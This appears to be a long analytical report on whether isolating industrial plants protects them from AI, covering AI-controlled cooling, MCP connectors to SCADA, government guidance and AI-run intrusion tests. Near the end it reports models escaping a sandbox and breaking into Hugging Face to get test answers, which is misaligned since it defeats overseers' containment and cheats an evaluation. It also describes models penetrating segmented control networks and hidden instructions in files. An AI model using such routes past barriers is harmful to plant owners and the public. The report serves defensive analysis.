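Google was early to let a cloud-hosted model change settings on live equipment. In 2016 it introduced a model that recommended ways to cool its data centers with less energy, and operators carried out the recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centers.

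Every five minutes, the cloud software collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence or that broke the operators' safety limits. It then sent the most efficient remaining actions to the data center, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.

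This system belongs in the grade of changing settings within limits enforced on site because of the local check. An intruder in the cloud software could have switched off the limits there, but those in the data center would still have applied.

Operators could switch at any time from AI control to the on-site rules that ordinarily run such equipment. If the AI violated a safety limit, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Google also restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. Even so, cooling efficiency was 12 percent better than past performance at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later.

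Gamble and Gao's account is old, and it describes their own employer's system. Google also owned the cloud, the data centers and the cooling equipment. A water utility that let an outside provider's model set its pumps would also have to trust that company's staff and software updates. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's system as still running, but the 40 percent energy saving it cites is the figure Google announced in 2016 for the recommendation system, so the article is poor evidence of how the cooling works today.

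### What followed Google's system

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind next tried the method on other organizations' equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials with Trane, a maker of building systems, at a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software uses the results of actions to learn which ones work best.

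Every five minutes, the software took in 50 measurements and considered 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, including whether to turn machines on or off. Several neural networks predicted the effects of each combination, and the software used the spread of their predictions to estimate uncertainty. It kept a combination only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average prediction, σ the spread, α a chosen safety factor and u the limit. For example, if the average predicted water temperature is 7.0 °C, the spread is 0.3 °C and α is 2, the sum is 7.6 °C, so the software would discard the combination if the limit were 7.5 °C.

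Trane's building management system then ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. If no available action was safe, the software handed control back to the building's ordinary rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the AI and Trane's usual controller. In these two temporary field experiments, energy use was about 9 percent lower with the AI at the university and 13 percent lower at the complex.

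The survey does not count Google's own cooling system as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because it may have used predictive control instead. Luo and colleagues, who include Google and DeepMind staff, describe the system's algorithm as similar to their own. Gamble and Gao clearly describe the system's write path, which is the same whichever method it used.

Jim Gao, Gamble's co-author, later co-founded Phaidra. In March, Phaidra (2026) announced an AI agent that sends set points to the units that pump liquid coolant to racks of AI chips. A conventional controller responds only after the coolant's temperature changes, which can take three to five minutes. Phaidra's agent monitors the racks' power use instead and responds in under ten seconds. In tests on working data centers, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 percent. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, is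 extending the agent across its liquid-cooled data centers.

This shows that AI changes settings in live facilities today, but it does not show that a cloud-hosted model does so. According to Phaidra's security page, the customer's own team reviews and installs updates. The page does not specify whether the agent runs in Phaidra's cloud or on the customer's hardware, or what checks a set point before the cooling unit accepts it.

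Phaidra also sells an agent that adjusts a data center's electricity use in response to grid conditions, as described in the company's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure*. An AI model can thus affect the grid by changing a large customer's demand, without a connection to the utility's control system.

### Connectors for language models

Google's model and its successors were built for one job. A general-purpose language model can use a plant's SCADA system if someone installs a connector, usually one that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released this standard in November 2024 to let AI models use other software. A connector gives the model a list of tools, such as "read a value" and "write a value", and describes each one.

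ETM, a Siemens subsidiary, makes the SCADA software WinCC OA and publishes a connector for it. Among the requests that ETM professional control's *WinCC OA MCP Server* suggests is an instruction to set pump P-101 to 50 percent. With a cloud-hosted model, it would work like this:

1. An engineer types the request into an AI program on her computer, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop.
2. The program sends the request and the list of tools to the model in Anthropic's data center.
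3. The model replies with the name of the writing tool, the pump's identifier and the value 50.
4. The program on her computer passes this reply to the connector.
5. The connector writes the value into the SCADA system, which sends it to the pump's controller.

The model sends its command in reply to a request from inside the plant, so a firewall that allows only outbound connections would let it through. An inspection rule that blocks write commands from outside would not stop it either, because the industrial command starts inside the plant. Control Design's *What is model context protocol?* gives a similar example, in which software translates "Stop motor 3" into the exact addresses and industrial protocol that the equipment uses.

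ETM warns users that changes made through the connector directly affect the industrial process, and tells them to test it in a safe environment first. But its sample configuration includes the tool that makes these changes, so an owner who wants a read-only connection has to remove that tool from a list in a text file.

Claude Desktop normally asks the user to approve a tool before using it. The model stays at the advisory grade if an engineer reads and approves each change, but users can also approve a tool permanently. The model can then change settings without review, and the limits in the controller determine whether it can do harm. If the controller has no limits, the model has direct command of the pump.

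Siemens promotes a design for connecting plants to cloud-hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through this connector. Siemens lists "controlled execution of operational commands" among the design's capabilities, but does not name a plant that uses the design to command equipment.

A rival product is at an earlier stage. Inductive Automation (2025) announced a connector for its Ignition SCADA software in September 2025, then released an unsupported test version with no ready-made tools. Users write a script for each tool they want, so a model can change a pump's speed only if someone has written a script that does so.

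Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access* summarizes a survey of people who downloaded the module. About 80 percent wanted help with development, such as writing scripts and building operator screens, and about 75 percent used Claude Desktop. One user built a machine simulator with the module but advised against using his tools in production.

The industry is also making its data easier for models to interpret. In April, the OPC Foundation (2026), which maintains a common standard for exchanging industrial data, announced plans to convert more than 430 specifications into formats suited to AI. These specifications define what the data from particular kinds of equipment means. With the converted versions, a model would need less help from an engineer to understand an unfamiliar plant.

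There appears to be no public account of a named plant where a cloud-hosted language model changes settings on live equipment without a person approving each change. Vendors have built connectors that make this possible, but it is unknown how many owners have used them this way, and those who have may see little reason to publicize it.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and eight partner agencies published their principles for AI in operational technology on December 3, 2025. The principles list typical uses of AI at each level of the Purdue model. At levels 0 to 3, these are mostly predictive models, such as one that looks for early signs of wear in a pump. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The list describes common practice and does not prohibit other uses, though the agencies' advice also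 favors this arrangement.

The agencies prefer systems in which the plant pushes data out, or passes it through a broker, and the AI has no standing access to the plant. Where data has to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer. In their example of good monitoring, a maintenance model can read plant data but not change anything.

They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because a model can produce plausible but false information. They also advise owners to define when any AI-controlled process reverts to conventional automation or manual operation. Google's 2018 system had such a fallback.

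The guidance also covers vendors, some of whose industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to find out where the models run, ask whether the product can work without continuous internet access, and keep the ability to disable its AI features. They also recommend recording an AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. A waterworks that required this of its pump manufacturer could tell whether an engineer or an AI agent had made a change.

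All of this is advice. The document says it imposes no requirements, and the NSA's summary (2025) recommends pushing data to a separate AI system only "where appropriate". An owner who connects a language model directly to a SCADA server would go against the agencies' advice but would not break any rule in the document.

Human approval works better for some tasks than others. A system like Google's makes 288 decisions a day, probably too many for a person to check carefully, so it relies more on limits in the local controller. Opening a breaker or stopping a chlorine pump is rarer and has larger consequences, so requiring a person's approval makes more sense.

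### Models that run on site

Owners who don't want to send plant data to an outside provider can run a model in-house. They can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own servers. Some companies also sell isolated versions of their commercial models. Since 2025, for example, Google has offered its Gemini models on hardware that a customer can run with no connection to Google or the internet.

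The NERC CIP standards discourage some utilities from using the cloud, which makes on-site models attractive to them. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, sums up utilities' position under the standards as "No cloud" and describes a tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that uses an on-site model to help operators interpret SCADA alarms. The laboratory, then named NREL, had already published what it called the first research on language models for decisions in a grid control room. According to Khuhro, EPRI is also exploring control-room applications that can run on site with open-weight models.

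In November 2024, the utility PG&E announced that it would use AI software from the startup Atomic Canyon on site at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The software helps staff search the plant's large collection of technical documents and does not operate the reactors.

Smaller models can run inside the control equipment. In the Industrial Ethernet Book (2026), the German manufacturer Beckhoff advertises software that runs a trained model as part of a controller's program. Such a model needs no network to reach the machine and can act much faster than one in a distant data center. Engineers can surround it with ordinary code that rejects values outside a safe range.

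The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that AI systems running on site often still use the cloud for model updates, monitoring data or fallback. A plant that installs one may therefore open an internet connection it did not have before. If the fallback is a cloud-hosted model, the control room will be using that model whenever the local one fails.

A fully isolated plant has to bring in updates by hand or through an inward channel. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. A digital signature can confirm that the file is the one the developer released, but the owner still has to test the new version before relying on it, because nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its parameters. The Canadian agency warns that working offline can delay security patches too.

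The provider of a cloud-hosted model can update it without the plant doing anything. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that an update can change the recommendation on an operator's screen without going through the utility's procedure for approving changes. The owner of an isolated model decides when to install a new version, but also takes on work that a cloud provider would otherwise do. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) explains that customers who run models on their own infrastructure become responsible for establishing that that infrastructure can be trusted.

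The isolation argument does not apply to on-site models, because they are already inside the barrier. If the waterworks installed a language model on a server in its control network and let it write to the SCADA system, the model could stop every pump even if the plant's air gap were perfect. Only the network divisions inside the plant, the permissions on the SCADA server and the limits in the controllers would restrict it.

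The air gap would still keep outsiders from giving the model live instructions and keep the model from contacting other systems. But someone could carry in a manual or log file with instructions hidden in its text, and the model might follow them.

### Premise 3 in current practice

Google's cooling system shows that the third premise is not always true. By 2018, a cloud-hosted model was changing settings on live equipment without a person approving each change. The local limits restricted what the model could do but did not stop it from sending commands.

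The "nearly all" version fits the public record much better. The known projects that use cloud AI at large US grid operators are limited to analysis and advice, and NERC's standards make it very hard for those operators to go further. The detailed accounts of AI changing settings come mostly from cooling systems, where a bad decision usually does less harm than it would on the grid. For language models, there is good evidence that some products can send commands, but little evidence that plants let them do so unsupervised.

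The public record probably misses some cases. Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and operators are already experimenting with AI tools on their own, often without clear rules for how the tools may interact with critical systems. Outside the large grid sites, the main restraint is the caution of owners and their staff. Where a connector like ETM's is already installed, an engineer can give a cloud-hosted model write access by adding one tool to a configuration file, without changing the firewall.

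## Whether separation stops intrusions carried out by AI

An intruder can connect a cloud-hosted model to a plant's network. The isolation argument addresses this case in its fourth premise, that neither an AI nor a person using one can break in.

### How a model in a data center gets onto a network

A language model only produces text. To act on a network, it needs a relay, which is a person or program that runs its commands on a connected computer and returns the results. A person can do this by copying from a chat window, while a program can do it many times a minute. A cloud-hosted model stays in its data center while the relay runs its commands elsewhere. In the tests behind its Cyber Weapon Index, the US defense contractor Booz Allen (2026) has each model issue commands through an attacker's computer.

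Suppose an intruder has a stolen password for the waterworks' remote-access gateway. A relay program on his laptop logs in and passes on commands from the internet-hosted model, which can then do whatever the account allows. The gateway records a laptop logging in with a valid password. The utility has not authorized any AI, and the intrusion uses only a link that the utility set up for its own staff.

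The relay cannot send a command across an air gap or back through a data diode that only lets data out, so these barriers work as well against a model as against a person. But an intruder with enough skill and enough attempts may get past firewalls, passwords and network divisions, and a capable model supplies both cheaply.

The model's provider may also refuse to help an attacker. Every US provider of leading models in Booz Allen's October index restricts autonomous attacks in some way. But attackers can run the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash on their own computers, where no provider monitors it. The model is then no longer cloud-hosted, but the plant's defenses still have to stop the same commands.

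### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

Booz Allen's October 2026 study is the closest public test of the fourth premise. In a laboratory, the company connected hundreds of office and control devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm, in layered zones like those of a working factory. The testers told the AI models where each part of the network began and ended, but gave them no engineering documents or advice about control equipment (Pogorelec, 2026, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*). The models met the objective in all eight scenarios. In the last one, they took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

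In a test described in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), one model got from the perimeter into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Timing began with the perimeter already compromised, so the figure excludes the time an intruder needs to get through a plant's outer defenses. But segmentation is meant to block the route from the perimeter to the controls, and it failed to stop the model in this test.

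Firewalls, network divisions and security software slowed the models or flagged their activity, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. But the models often found another way. One discovered that a single SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices in both of the factory's production areas, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Stricter zones would not have helped much, because the gateway presumably needed those connections to function.

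A careful owner's plant would probably be harder to break into. The models relied mostly on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, which owners can change but often don't, as in Poland. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a security team was trying to remove the models. The "eight out of eight" figure counts objectives that the models reached at least once, so it is not a success rate over repeated attempts. Booz Allen's findings about AI attacks also support the case for a product it sells, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*.

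The test rules made the models pause for a person's approval before anything physical happened, a step an attacker would leave out. The laboratory was isolated from the outside world, but Booz Allen had to give the models a way into the test network, so the study does not show what they would do against an air gap.

The office network in front of a plant may not delay a model for long either. Booz Allen's index tests models on office networks. In September, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the only one of 18 models to complete the whole intrusion. Constantin reports that inexpensive supporting software then enabled others to match it. By October 28, Claude Opus 5 was gaining full administrative control in every attempt.

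### The British industrial range

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on two simulated networks, or ranges. One, called Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site. The other imitates a company's office network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, or about 14 hours of work for a human expert. In the institute's March 2026 results, the best of seven models completed about 15.6 of those steps, at roughly £65 per attempt (LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*).

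Two months later, Claude Mythos became the first model to complete the industrial attack. It succeeded in about 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the office attack, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. The difference could be chance rather than evidence that plants are harder to break into than offices, because with only ten attempts, a result of 3 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent.

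If attacks succeeded 30 percent of the time, a network would be poorly protected against an attacker who could try again. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, and the attempts would cost very little. At a real plant the attempts would not be independent, because a failed one might alert the staff, who could then change passwords or disconnect. The institute's ranges have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so they measure whether a model can get through an unmonitored network.

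That is more realistic than it sounds, because few owners in the SANS surveys can detect activity near their controllers. Models have also improved since May, so the newest ones would probably complete Cooling Tower more often than Mythos did.

### The Pacific Northwest water plant

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, worked with Anthropic on a more defensive project. Its researchers wanted to replay known attacks quickly, fix what they found and replay the attacks to test the fixes. In summer 2025 they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of prepared software tools and had it attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, they estimate that the model reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks.

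When one of the prepared tools failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude chose a different known method and continued. Booz Allen reported the same adaptability a year later in a much weaker model.

The project is poor evidence about separation. Anthropic's account omits how the simulated network was divided and whether the model started inside it. The researchers also supplied the tools and chose the attack, which a real intruder would have to do themselves. The time saved is still relevant, because attacking a plant used to require weeks of specialist work.

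### What has happened at real utilities

In January 2026 an intruder used commercial AI models to attack the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a campaign against several Mexican government organizations. Dragos, which examined the case for its effect on control systems, called Claude "the primary technical executor of the intrusion", according to Claw Times. Claude identified industrial control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them, and picked out a management interface as a possible way to reach them.

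Pogorelec reports that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The separation between office and plant therefore seems to have held, although it is unclear whether the barrier stopped the attacker or the attacker lost interest. The intruder, not the utility, connected Claude to the network, and the model got as close to the controls as the intruder's access allowed.

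Elsewhere, a group that US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran has attacked controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the attackers exploited no software flaw, because the controllers were open to the internet. They copied project files and manipulated the data on operators' screens. The article also describes attacks that caused flooding and loss of water pressure at utilities in at least seven US states, and one that took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. It is unclear how much AI contributed to any of these attacks.

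According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on December 5, 2026, that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. A campaign can target a utility without reaching anything beyond its email system, so the warning is better evidence of attempted intrusions than of failed separation.

### Agents that left their test environments

AI companies also use network separation when they test a model's hacking ability. They run the model in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from real systems. In 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a sandbox, reached the open internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did this to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and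 a more capable unreleased model, which OpenAI was running with fewer safeguards against hacking requests.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. So did the AI Security Institute and a private testing company, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. The institute's case differs from OpenAI's because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test*. Its AI system misused a connection it already had, much as an agent in a vendor's support session might.

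OpenAI's case is more worrying for plant owners because the separation failed even though OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its models and more expertise than almost any water utility. The models found a network path out of the sandbox, so it cannot have been air-gapped. A plant that relies on firewalls and software permissions depends on the same kind of barrier.

The comparison is limited because the models started inside the sandbox, whereas an intruder usually starts outside the plant. There also appears to be no public report of an escaped agent reaching control equipment. But the incident does show, contrary to what some people think, that a model can attack a network without a person telling it to. In October, CISA and the NSA led new guidance urging developers to harden their sandboxes. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier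 AI systems*, notes that the guidance is voluntary.

### Does a shortage of specialists still protect plants?

Plants have long benefited from how few attackers understand them. An intruder who can empty a company's bank account may not know what a PLC does. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that some security specialists think AI is removing this protection but also giving defenders new tools.

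The security company Frenos tested the planning part of this skill by giving ten models information about possible targets and asking them to plan how to achieve particular objectives. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the ten produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36 percent of attempts, and the strongest American one in 5 percent. Frenos did not name the models, and the test included no network barrier protecting the targets.

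Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas says a model that gets inside a network can map it slowly and quietly for as long as necessary. Volt Typhoon's members did this for years at a limited number of organizations. With AI, a group of the same size could presumably do it at many more.

Others think that physical damage still requires knowledge of the particular site. Stuxnet's makers needed the plant's design, and probably a replica. A model's ability to move a robotic arm does not show that it can identify which movement would wreck the production line, or which of 300 valves matters. People who hold this view also say that basic defenses still work. According to CISA warnings cited in the OT Cyber Coalition's report, AI-generated attack scripts exploit familiar weaknesses such as exposed devices and outdated software (The IT Nerd). Taking a controller off the internet defeats scripts like these,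 whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Large, precise sabotage does require knowledge of the site, but that requirement protects plants less than it used to. Much of the knowledge is in files that an intruder can copy. The Iran-linked group took project files, which describe what a controller does, and a model can read them much faster than a person can. Help Net Security also reports a concern from the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are giving public AI models details of their control problems, which may eventually be used against the firms.

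An attacker who only wants to stop a plant needs to know much less. In Poland, the intruders at the smaller heating plant needed about a week of exploring before they shut down its turbine. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial equipment, so even an attacker who fails for lack of knowledge might interrupt a service.

It is harder to judge whether basic defenses still work, because no public test appears to have tried a current model against a plant that had all of them and a team watching the network. Most real intrusions with a known cause involved an exposed device or a weak password, which suggests that removing these would stop many attackers. Booz Allen's models also exploited weak passwords, but the gateway with 14 open connections was a normal part of the control system, and changing passwords would not have removed it.

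### Premise 4

The fourth premise is false as a universal statement, because people have broken into control systems in Ukraine, Norway and Poland, and a person with a model's help can do anything that person could do alone. The AI tests also show that a model can do most of the work itself, at least on networks with ordinary segmentation and no active defenders.

A defender of the premise could still argue that nearly all plants would withstand such an attack. The Monterrey case supports this, though several newer models have since surpassed the one involved. The test results and the poor segmentation that Dragos finds at many of its clients count against it. No known AI-run attack has reached a plant's controls and caused damage, which is somewhat reassuring, but this may have more to do with attackers' aims and providers' restrictions than with the networks.

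Physical barriers have a much better record than configured ones. No public test or incident shows a remote model crossing a real air gap or sending a command back through an outward diode. Firewalls, passwords and zones mostly delay an intruder, which helps only if someone uses the time to respond. If an intrusion takes 16 minutes to get from the perimeter to the controls, a plan to disconnect during an attack will often be too late unless software raises the alarm and a person on shift has the authority to cut the link at once.
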